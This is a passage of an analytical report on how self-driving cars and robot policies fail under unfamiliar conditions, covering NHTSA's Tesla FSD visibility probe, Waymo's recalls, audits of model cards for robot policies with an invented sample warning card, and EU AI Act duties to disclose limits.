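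NHTSA has asked for emails, test records and safety assessments related to a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes the request as a sign that the investigation has turned to the removal of radar. The document's contents are not public, and its title, though suggestive, can't show what Tesla's engineers concluded.

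### A quieter alert and bolder claims

In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they need to intervene. In takeover experiments, drivers generally responded faster to a sound than to a visual alert alone. There could still be a good reason for the change. If the alert often sounded in light mist that FSD could handle, drivers might have learned to ignore it, and removing the chime would reserve it for more serious trouble. Tesla would need data on drivers' responses to show that the change achieved this.

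The letter also quotes 15 public claims from Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. For each claim, Tesla must say whether it matches what the system was designed to do and has done in tests or use, whether it implies more capability than the system has, and whether Tesla plans to correct or clarify it.

Several claims concern the conditions under investigation. After someone posted that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Musk replied, "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Tesla responded to a video of FSD driving in a whiteout by writing that it "can drive in whiteout conditions". One successful drive may make that statement literally true, but it doesn't show how often FSD would fail in a whiteout.

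Tesla also wrote that its cars together cover half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and that this training data lets FSD react safely to any strange situation, however rare. At that rate, about 206 million miles a day, the fleet would meet a situation that occurs once in a billion miles about every five days. But Tesla would still have to find the recording, add it to the training data and check that the policy had learned the right response. The nine crashes happened in conditions far more common than one in a billion miles.

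Other claims could affect how closely drivers watch the road. Tesla's website says that FSD "Drives for You", with a smaller footnote saying that the driver must actively supervise it. When a user asked whether a new version allowed texting while driving, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". He also shared a video of a driver making espresso and leaning the seat back until the steering wheel is out of reach.

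NHTSA requires Tesla to list the activities it considers acceptable while FSD is on and assess how each affects a driver's ability to intervene. If Tesla relies on experiments, it must say how it recruited the participants. Recruitment matters because engineers who know the system would probably react faster than ordinary owners. The agency also wants evidence of what owners understand about FSD's limits, which a list of the warnings they received would not provide.

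### Tesla's response

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes, the alerts and reducing false detections. Tesla said it needed more time to find and compile the material. The August deadline still applied to the questions about the detector's training data, the change of colour and chime, and the 15 public claims.

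No public version of the answers appears to have been released by early December 2026, and the case still appears to be open. A public version might not reveal much. According to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025), an earlier set of Tesla's answers has no public version because Tesla asked the agency to keep the whole response confidential. Tesla also asked to keep marked parts of its data on 22 incidents confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). Owners may therefore not learn how well a detector they depend on works, even if a regulator does.

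### A flood that the car detected

Waymo's recalled cars have no driver to respond to an alert, so the software has to choose a safe action itself or call on remote staff. The table lists four recalls. A recall here is a formal declaration of a safety defect, and the remedy may be only new software or restrictions on where the cars drive.

| Recall | Cars | Remedy at the time | Is distribution shift the cause? |
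|---|---|---|---|
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | New software | Waymo blames a software release |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Smaller operating domain | Plausible, but the car detected the water |
| Freeway construction, June 2026 | 3,871 | New software and operating changes | Plausible where cars failed to recognise the zone |
| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving | Plausible, with no detailed cause made public |

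The flood case began on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. The fallback failed even though the detector worked, so a test that scored only the detector's accuracy would have counted this as a success.

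Floods on fast roads are rare, so the software that chose the response may have had few similar cases to learn from. But the report restricts the defect to "higher speed roadways", which could also point to a rule that engineers wrote, perhaps to avoid stopping in fast traffic. Waymo left the form's cause field blank.

On the day of the incident, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain by changing their maps and adding weather controls to keep them away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This kind of remedy works without improving the policy, but only if someone knows in advance where water may collect. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

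A month after the incident, Waymo suspended all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributes the suspension to extreme weather and to cars driving into flooded areas. The April restrictions were probably too narrow, or too hard to apply accurately as the weather changed.

### Construction zones, twice

Also in April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

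A failure to recognise a layout of cones and signs would fit distribution shift, because crews move them from day to day and a car may meet a layout unlike any in its training data. The software could also recognise the cones but wrongly treat another hazard as more urgent, which could happen even in a familiar scene. The report does not give the number of cars that made each mistake.

Waymo's June software aimed to improve recognition and correct the priorities. It also made cars slow down when they detected that they may be in a construction zone, which provides some protection when recognition is uncertain. Waymo made remote staff better able to help a car that had entered a zone, and began resuming freeway trips on 25 June.

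The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide and recalled its whole driverless fleet. Its other recall that day concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

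The June remedy may have fixed the known situations without covering new ones. Xiao and colleagues found a similar limit in robot experiments, where training on some altered scenes helped much less with combinations of changes. But the incidents alone don't show that the remedy failed to reduce risk. If Waymo's cars drove many more freeway miles in October than in May, the incident rate per mile could have fallen even as incidents continued.

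Waymo says that none of the 11 autumn incidents caused a collision or injury. This is only somewhat reassuring, because even if the incidents were independent, 11 without a collision would be compatible with a collision risk of up to about 24% per incident. The three on 9 November were probably related, which weakens the evidence further.

### School buses and a software release

Waymo's school-bus recall shows that a policy can start to fail because its supplier changes it, even if the roads stay the same. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus but then drove past it while the lights were still flashing and the arm was still out.

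Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a release dated 20 August 2025 that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved.

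On Waymo's account, the initial fault could be described as a shift inside the system rather than a change in road conditions, because the part that chose actions began to receive different predictions. Waymo's report does not show whether those predictions fell outside what that part had encountered in training. A good test of the old software would not have revealed the fault in the new software.

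Waymo dates the first known event to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and installed a fix in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. NHTSA opened its own investigation in October after a media report about one car. In November, the Austin school district sent a letter listing 19 incidents. One car drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

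Incidents continued after the correction. The National Transportation Safety Board, a separate federal agency that investigates accidents, is examining two from January 2026, among others, and has not yet determined their cause. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to investigate whether the recall's remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents came after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished the correction, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

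The query is meant to determine whether the later incidents had the original cause, a different software fault, or a distribution shift, such as an unusual bus or road layout. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That may reflect better software, but schools also close for much of the summer. Citations also miss some events, including the first one Waymo identified.

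### When the supplier also runs the cars

Waymo develops the policy, owns the cars and decides where they go, so it could apply the flood restrictions to every car on the day of the incident. Waymo states in its recall reports that it did not need to notify owners because it owns the cars itself. It also has field data from the whole fleet, which helped it find the first school-bus event without a complaint or citation.

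Tesla can also update its cars' software, and could in principle prevent FSD from starting in fog. But its customers decide when and where to drive, and many have paid for a feature that Tesla advertises as working "wherever it's available". Restricting the conditions in which FSD operates would take away part of what they paid for. An alert leaves the decision to the owner, so it helps only if the detector works and the driver responds.

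Some warnings are still needed when the same company develops and owns a self-driving car. A road worker or a child leaving a bus can't consult a manual for the approaching car, and a notice to Waymo as its owner doesn't help them. Their safety depends on the conditions in which the car is allowed to drive and on how it behaves. A warehouse worker beside a robot arm is in a similar position if the arm's supplier also runs it as a service.

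### The companies' safety statistics

Both companies argue that their systems make driving safer overall. Waymo says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, as Rivers notes. In Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company says its cars have one twelfth as many injury crashes involving pedestrians as human drivers do. Tesla has said that using FSD makes driving "even safer", one of the 15 claims NHTSA asked it to support.

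These figures are compatible with the recalls, because a car that never gets tired or drunk could avoid most ordinary crashes and still mishandle floods and school buses. When Waymo's Safety Board decided on the school-bus recall, it also considered how often human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses. Judging whether robotaxis reduce total harm requires the overall rate, but a road crew needs the rate in construction zones.

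The overall crash rate also depends on the operating domain. Suppose a fleet has one crash per million miles in ordinary conditions and 30 per million in difficult ones, which make up 2% of its miles, for an overall rate of 1.58. If the company stops driving in the difficult conditions, the rate falls 37%, to 1, although the policy has not changed. This makes the company's passengers safer, but a comparison with human drivers is fair only if it also leaves out human miles in floods and on freeways and counts the same kinds of crash for both.

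For FSD, the statistics measure a car and a human driver together. A driver who brakes in time prevents FSD's mistake from becoming a crash, so a low crash rate can't show how the policy would do alone. This matters because Tesla began unsupervised robotaxi rides in Austin in January 2026 with the same FSD software, according to Electrek (2026).

### What incident reports leave out

Some crashes are reported to NHTSA late or not at all. Tesla told the agency that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also auditing Tesla's compliance with the Standing General Order. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) says that the agency found numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more before they were reported.

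The most violent crashes can be the easiest for an automatic reporting system to miss. The office of Senator Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, pointed out in a letter that a crash may destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. This has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that poor mobile coverage and damaged communication equipment can affect its data.

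The public may learn little even from a reported crash. Electrek reports that Tesla's robotaxis had been in at least 14 crashes by February 2026, and that Tesla has withheld the descriptions of them as confidential business information. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe how redactions limit what outsiders can learn from the federal records. Without a description, a reader can't tell whether fog or glare contributed to a crash.

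Definitions also affect the count. For the visibility case, NHTSA counts a crash if FSD was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began, so a crash still counts if FSD handed control to the driver just before impact. A crash would not count if the driver had taken over 20 seconds before it began, even if FSD had put the car in a dangerous position.

Investigators also can't tell from crash files how often a detector works, because a timely alert usually prevents the crash. For example, a detector might give a timely alert in 950 of 1,000 drives into fog. If a crash follows one in 1,000 timely alerts and one in ten missed alarms, there will be about six crashes, five of them after missed alarms. An investigator who saw only the crashes might conclude that the detector nearly always fails, when it fails 5% of the time. NHTSA requested true and false positives to try to get the data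 that crash files leave out.

The nine crashes alone do not give a crash rate, which also depends on how far the cars drove in comparable conditions. Nine crashes in a million miles of poor visibility would be 100 times the rate of nine in 100 million. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode since July 2024, but not for a breakdown by weather or visibility, so even a complete answer would not show FSD's crash rate in fog.

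## Surveys of what released policies tell their users

NHTSA could order Tesla to list the conditions its software can't recognise, but someone who downloads a robot policy has to rely on what the developer chose to publish. Surveys of public documentation have found that few developers describe their models' limits in any detail. The documents released with well-known robot policies contain some useful warnings about unfamiliar robots, cameras and lighting, but the documents compared below include no detector for unfamiliar conditions and no success rates under them.

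### The documents meant to carry warnings

Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a record of one or two pages, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists its nine sections: model details, intended uses, factors that may affect performance, performance metrics, test data, training data, quantitative results, ethical issues, and warnings and advice.

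The quantitative analyses matter most for distribution shift. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) notes that Mitchell and colleagues wanted separate results for different groups of people, for "domain-relevant conditions" and for combinations of these. For the warehouse arm, that would mean one success rate in daylight, another with glossy cartons and a third with both. But Mitchell and colleagues' two examples were a smile detector and a classifier of toxic comments, and neither system's outputs affect its next inputs. None of the nine sections is specifically about compounding errors, alarms or fallbacks.

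*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2022) describes a document for systems that learn from rewards. The developer states what the system optimises and updates the document as the system and its use change. According to *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), the document should also cover intended and demonstrated performance in a particular domain. For the CoinRun agent, the line "Rewarded for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end" could have shown readers that training did not distinguish between reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

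A system card covers a whole product, including the software and safeguards around the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish them with new models, but there is no common template for what they must state about training conditions or limits.

The supplier of a driving system states its operating domain, which can include road types, speeds, weather and times of day. The statement need not describe the training data or give a success rate within those limits. Limits of this kind are useful because drivers can check them. A driver can tell whether the car is on a motorway in daylight, but not whether it has entered a "challenging environment".

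### How often developers describe limits

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face as they stood in October 2022. Of these, 32,111 had a model card. Developers had filled in a training section in 74.3% of the cards, an evaluation section in 15.4% and a limitations section in 17.4%. About 7% of all the repositories therefore had a limitations section. Among the 100 most downloaded models with cards, 39.0% had one.

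A completed limitations section may still contain little that helps a user. Among those top 100 cards, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as "not intended for production". Across all cards, only 27.2% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the model itself. Developers also tended to report one average for a whole test set, which can hide the conditions in which a model does badly.

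A larger survey suggests little has changed. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a program to extract documentation for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The program found technical limitations for 16.7% of them and a safety-risk assessment for 9.8%. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

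Some of these figures may be too low because the program missed information in the model cards. For example, it found no statement of intended use for any model, although some cards clearly contain one. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction rules may affect the results. The sample is also weak evidence about robot policies because 84% of it is text generators.

Popular models are more likely to have documentation. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a model card and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Chae and colleagues identified safety content by searching for keywords, most often on information security, on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and on bias. A card can cover all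 of these topics without mentioning unfamiliar conditions. They also found that safety sections often consisted of general disclaimers, with no test procedure or observed failures. Within the 500, the number of downloads did not predict how thorough the documentation was.

Smaller audits had similar results. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that roughly 60% of the 100 cards it sampled listed out-of-scope uses, and that the cards often mentioned limitations but rarely explained them in depth. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found evaluation results for only 5.55% of the software-engineering models it examined.

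For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of public information about each of 30 software agents, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. They found no information for 17% of all entries and 56% of the safety entries (135 of 240). They found published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four products. An agent can encounter web pages and tools that no test of the model included. The companies had four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. A blank entry means that Staufer and colleagues found no published information, though the company may still have run tests.

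Surveys that read only model cards can also miss information published elsewhere. *ES-Trace* (2026) found more disclosure when it followed links from the cards to technical papers, and it recommends treating a card as a starting point. This is good advice for auditors, but a buyer may read only the card. Most of these surveys count sections or keywords, so they can't show how many developers name the conditions in which they tested their policies.

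### What the documents for robot policies contain

The table compares documents for seven policies. OpenVLA has a conventional model card. For π₀ and its successors, the main page of Physical Intelligence's code repository, *openpi*, serves as the model card. NVIDIA spreads its information over several pages. The pages for GR00T N1.6 include *GR00T-N1.6-3B* and a separate page on limits, *Explainability*. Those for GR00T N1.7 include a copy of *Model Overview* posted by another user and the *GR00T N1.7 FAQ*.

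Two of the policies are versions of GR00T N1.7 that developers trained further. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.7 ApplePnP V1* (2026) picks up apples, and Robocurve's *GR00T N1.7* (2026) controls a pair of YAM arms. The SmolVLA entry relies on yrrhall's copy of the model card, *SmolVLA (LeRobot)*.

| Policy | Training conditions | Tested range | Known weaknesses | Detector and error rates | Recommended response | Notice of later findings |
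|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 970,000 episodes from a named collection | Left to a linked paper | New robots and setups | None | Collect demonstrations and retrain | None |
| openpi | Over 10,000 hours of robot data | Robots and tasks named, no rates | Other robots; one version may follow instructions less well | None | Retrain on own data | Dated list, mainly of new features |
| GR00T N1.6 | Types of data named | Measures named, no results | Changing surroundings and lighting | None | Add varied data; user supplies safeguards | None |
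| GR00T N1.7 | 13 datasets, several robots | Tasks named, no rates | Shadows, camera movement, new shapes, retries (in the FAQ) | None | Add varied data and corrections; user supplies safeguards | None |
| GR00T N1.7, apples | 402 demonstrations on one type of robot | Apple tasks on that robot, no rate | None | None | Test further with own data | None |
| GR00T N1.7, YAM arms | About 5,145 episodes in three task families | Prediction error only | Other robots and tasks | None | Emergency stop, workspace limits | Link to any replacement version |
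| SmolVLA | None | None | None | None | Retrain on own data | None |

OpenVLA's developers warn that their models "do not zero-shot generalize to new (unseen) robot embodiments", so they won't work on a new type of robot without further training. A buyer with a different robot arm can act on this. The warning also covers setups missing from the training data, but that part is harder to apply because the buyer would have to know what almost a million training episodes contain. The model's page recorded 762,383 downloads in one month. An earlier edition of the AI Agent Index found no safety evaluations by OpenVLA's developers.

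Physical Intelligence warns that "π₀ may or may not work for you". The company explains that it developed the model for its own robots and doesn't expect every adaptation to succeed. This candid warning can't help a buyer estimate the chance of success. A note that one version "may not follow language commands as well" is more useful because it identifies something to test.

For GR00T N1.7, the main document gives processing times on nine kinds of hardware, often to a tenth of a millisecond, but no success rate for any task. The most specific warnings are in the FAQ, which lists hard shadows, significant changes of hue, large changes of viewpoint and very different object shapes as possible problems. The FAQ also says that NVIDIA has not released tests that isolate the effect of lighting, and recommends collecting 20 to 50 episodes under varied lighting.

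The FAQ also explains that the model has no memory of whether its last attempt failed. A user, edisimo, had reported the practical consequence for a GR00T model in *Collecting Recovery Demonstrations for Fine-Tuning GR00T*, where the robot drops an object and continues the task without it. That report is in a public discussion thread, so someone who reads only the model card won't find it.

Some phrases sound like statements about reliability but concern the licence. NVIDIA describes the apple policy as "ready for commercial or non-commercial use" without giving a success rate. In its launch post for GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA (2026) called the model "Factory-floor ready" and explained that commercial licensing allows production use. On its page about the limits of the earlier N1.6, NVIDIA states that it neither tested the model for "mission critical applications" that need functional safety nor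 intends it for them. NVIDIA (2026) plainly rules out "real-world clinical deployment" for a policy that moves sterilised boxes in simulation.

Robocurve published the fullest warning of the seven, though its page recorded only 139 downloads in a month. The warning rules out unattended operation, and operation near people without a hardware emergency stop and enforced limits on movement. Robocurve also says it has no success rates from simulation or a real robot. Its only test result is a prediction error of 0.00279 on held-out recordings, and it warns that "compounding-error effects are not captured", a limitation that the theory of behaviour cloning also identifies.

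The SmolVLA card is mostly code. It compares the policy's performance to that of much larger models but gives no test results or limits. Hugging Face's *SmolVLA* guide gives more practical advice, recommending about 50 episodes of the user's own task, with enough demonstrations of each variation.

Developers might reply that most of these are research models that users are expected to retrain, so the original success rates would not apply. That is a fair point about base models, but not about the apple policy, which NVIDIA has already trained for one task on one type of robot and exported for deployment.

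### A sample warning

A developer could write the missing part of a card for the imaginary warehouse arm as follows. All the numbers are invented. The developer ran the policy 200 times under each condition, and the last column gives a 95% confidence interval.

| Condition | Successes | Rate (%) | Interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 188 | 94 | 90–97 |
| New items of similar shape and weight | 164 | 82 | 76–87 |
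| Glossy cartons | 150 | 75 | 69–80 |
| Sunlight from one side | 142 | 71 | 64–77 |
| Overhead camera moved 5 cm | 122 | 61 | 54–67 |
| Glossy cartons and sunlight | 88 | 44 | 37–51 |

If glossy cartons and sunlight affected the policy independently, it would succeed in about 57% of attempts when both were present. The measured rate is 44%, which a buyer could not have calculated from the results for each condition alone.

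| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training | 4,000 demonstrations in one laboratory; ceiling lights; matt cartons; 60 items weighing 50 g to 1 kg |
| Not tested | Items over 1 kg; transparent or wet items; other grippers; camera moved more than 5 cm; instructions outside the supplied list; three or more changes at once; people reaching into the bin |
| Known failures | 170 failed grips, 90 drops, 60 items placed outside the carton, 26 wrong items |
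| Recovery | Recovered without help from 45 of 215 failed grips |
| Detector, training conditions | Caught 9 of 12 failures; false alarms in 9 of 188 successes |
| Detector, changed conditions | Caught 284 of 334 failures; false alarms in 133 of 666 successes |
| Timing | Under changed conditions, 240 of the 284 correct alarms left time to stop safely |
| Blind spot | In 30 of the 53 missed failures, the arm continued smoothly with an empty gripper |
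| Stop rule | Stop at every alarm. If 5 attempts in a block of 20 cause alarms, take the arm out of use until someone has checked the camera, lighting and items |
| Later findings | Applies to version 1.3 only; the developer emails registered users about new failures |

The lines on failures and recovery follow *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which sorts failures on a real arm into categories and measures how often a policy recovers without help. Operators learn more from a category than from a percentage; one who packs glass, for instance, will care more about drops than about failed grips.

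The detector lines give counts because percentages alone would not show how little evidence there is. A detector that catches 9 of 12 failures has a measured rate of 75%, but its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 91%. The timing line matters because, under changed conditions, the detector caught 85% of failures but only 72% in time to stop safely.

These figures also apply to only one version of the policy. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) reports simulated tests in which an improved policy produced fewer undetected failures of one type per run, but its monitor became worse at recognising the failures that remained. Suppose an update to the warehouse policy cuts failures from 20 to 5 per 100 attempts, and missed failures from 4 to 2. The arm is safer, but the detector now misses 40% of failures instead of 20%. The paper recommends reporting both comparisons,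 because publishing only one would mislead the buyer.

The stop rule is based on the alarm rates. Alarms occurred in 9% of attempts under training conditions (18 of 200) and in 42% under changed conditions (417 of 1,000). If attempts are independent, at least five alarms will occur in about 3% of 20-attempt blocks under training conditions, and in about 96% under an equal mix of the tested changes. Five alarms in a block are therefore strong evidence that conditions have changed, while a single alarm is weak evidence. The rule won't catch changes that the detector can't recognise.

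### What only the deployer can add

The developer can fill in all the lines above, because they describe the laboratory, the policy and the detector. An integrator who retrains the policy or changes the gripper would have to repeat the tests. Only the deployer can supply the following:

- the weights, surfaces, lighting and camera positions at the site, for comparison with the tested conditions
- the failure rate at the site, which determines how many alarms are real
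- who responds to an alarm, and how long they take to reach the arm
- whether stopping is safe at every point in the task
- any changes to the site since the last test

The developer can calculate how often the stop rule will halt the arm in the laboratory, but the deployer has to decide whether that rate is acceptable and who may restart the arm. *Policy Cards* (2025) makes a similar distinction, arguing that model cards describe how a developer trained or tested a system but not the rules it must follow in use. It proposes a separate machine-readable document for those rules, including when to escalate a problem.

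### Objections to detailed warnings

A developer can't list every unfamiliar condition, but it knows which conditions it tested and can tell users to treat everything else as untested. This warning is honest, but it doesn't make the policy safe. Even known conditions produce too many combinations to test. Seven factors with three settings each give 2,187 combinations, and 200 attempts at each would take about 304 days of continuous testing at one attempt per minute. The developer has to choose which combinations to test, and can reasonably start with the most likely ones.

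Another objection is that people won't read a long warning, and surveys of product users suggest that most don't read manuals. The sample warning is too long for a worker beside the arm, but it is meant for the integrator, who can turn parts of it into automatic safeguards. A scale under the bin can reject items over 1 kg, and the control software can count alarms and enforce the stop rule. The worker then needs only a short notice at the arm explaining what an alarm means and whom to call. Automatic safeguards work less well for conditions that are hard to measure, such as unfamiliar wording in an instruction.

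A complete card can also create false confidence. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete documentation as evidence of good evaluation. A developer could fill in every line of the sample card after testing ten easy items under perfect lighting. Publishing the number of attempts and the exact conditions makes weak tests easier to spot, but readers would still need an outside tester or access to the original records to find out whether the developer left out bad results.

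Companies may also fear that disclosure helps their rivals. A competitor could quote the 44% success rate in a sales pitch, or use a detailed account of the training data to decide where to collect its own. The second risk is easier to reduce, because a developer can publish success rates and list untested conditions without releasing the data or the training method. Some evidence also suggests that documentation attracts users. Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards, taking about 40 minutes each, for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared those models with 92 similar ones. Weekly downloads of the newly documented models rose moderately.

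That experiment didn't test whether publishing poor results attracts users, and its cards required no new robot trials. The 1,200 attempts behind the sample warning would take 20 hours at one per minute, not counting time to change the setup. A developer who pays for such tests and publishes the failures could still lose sales to one who publishes nothing, unless buyers or regulators demand the same information from both.

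## Statutes and regulations on disclosure and warnings

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed duty to tell users about a trained system's limits, but this duty starts only in December 2027, does not cover every policy, and does not apply directly to robots sold as machinery. For now, the main duties to warn users about a robot arm come from machinery law. A new EU directive on product liability determines who pays when the arm injures someone. The United States has detailed rules for cars that apply once a manufacturer has found a defect.

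### What applies now and what EU legislators postponed

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as screening job applicants. It can also be high-risk as a regulated product, such as a medical device, or as a safety component of one, but only if a law listed in Annex I covers the product and requires a third party to assess it.

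The duties for the listed uses were due to start in August 2026, and those for regulated products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | AI Act: first bans on certain practices, and the duty to promote AI literacy |
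| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: duties of companies that make general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: most remaining provisions, and national enforcement powers |
| 9 December 2026 | Product Liability Directive: deadline for national laws |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act: high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act: high-risk duties for products in Annex I; matching requirements for AI in machinery |

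The literacy duty is therefore already in force, in a softer form. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. A warehouse could probably comply by teaching its workers what the arm's alarms mean. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that enforcement can begin in practice only where a member state has set up its authority.

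A company that follows an official EU standard can presume it complies with the matching part of the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then. It covers quality management, so suppliers still have no official standard for testing a policy under changed conditions.

Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the duties even after the start dates. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling units of the same type and model until it significantly changes the design. This rule is simple to apply to a lift but harder for a policy that its supplier retrains every month. The amended text does not specify whether new weights in an unchanged network count as a significant design change. A supplier might put off a useful retraining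 to avoid the risk that it counts as one.

### Instructions for use under Article 13

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* lists what the provider of a high-risk system must put in the instructions for use. The table takes the items that matter most for distribution shift and applies them to an imaginary surgical robot, which would be high-risk as a medical device.

| Required information | What the provider might write |
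|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Stitching straight skin wounds in adults |
| Tested and expected accuracy and robustness | Success rate for each type of wound, with the number of trials |
| Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect these | Glare from wet tissue; a camera that someone has moved |
| Known or foreseeable circumstances that may lead to harm | A patient who moves; bleeding that hides the wound |
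| Input specifications or information about the data, when appropriate | Number of recorded operations, hospitals and camera models |
| Human oversight measures | What each alarm means and how the surgeon takes over |
| Maintenance, including software updates | How often to recalibrate the camera |

The instructions must cover circumstances that may lead to harm, including "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider therefore can't leave a danger out of the instructions just by defining the intended purpose narrowly. If surgeons will predictably use the robot on curved wounds, the instructions must cover the risks of that use.

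Article 13 would require much of the information that documents for robot policies now omit. It does not expressly require a separate success rate for each changed condition, or the detector's rates of false and missed alarms. A regulator could argue that a detector is an oversight measure whose description is incomplete without error rates, but a provider could read the text less strictly. The instructions are for deployers, so Article 13 gives a patient or a worker beside the machine no right to see them.

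Under Article 10, training data must reflect the setting where the provider intends the system to work, as far as the intended purpose requires. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule on distribution shift. Article 14 requires providers to design their systems so that the people overseeing them can notice anomalies and stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on the system. Experiments on complacency suggest that this awareness alone won't keep people attentive for hours.

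### What dealers must check

A dealer who resells another company's high-risk AI system is a distributor under the EU AI Act. Before the dealer supplies the system, Article 24, reproduced at ai-act-law.eu, requires it to check that the system bears the CE marking (the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU requirements) and comes with the declaration of conformity and instructions for use. The dealer must also verify that the provider has given its name and address and has a quality management system, and that any importer has identified itself.

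None of these checks requires the dealer to run the policy. A dealer can see that the instructions exist but probably can't tell whether a stated 94% success rate is true.

The dealer's duties depend on what it knows. If information in its possession gives it reason to think that the system breaks the requirements, the dealer must not supply the system. If it has already sold the system, it must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure that the provider, the importer or another responsible company does so. If the system also endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the dealer must immediately inform the provider or importer and the authorities. Reports from three customers that a robot ignores its stop command would probably give the dealer reason to think that the robot breaks the requirements. A weakness of tying the duty to information the dealer has is that a dealer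 that keeps no record of complaints may find it easier to claim ignorance.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on the system.
- It substantially modifies the system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

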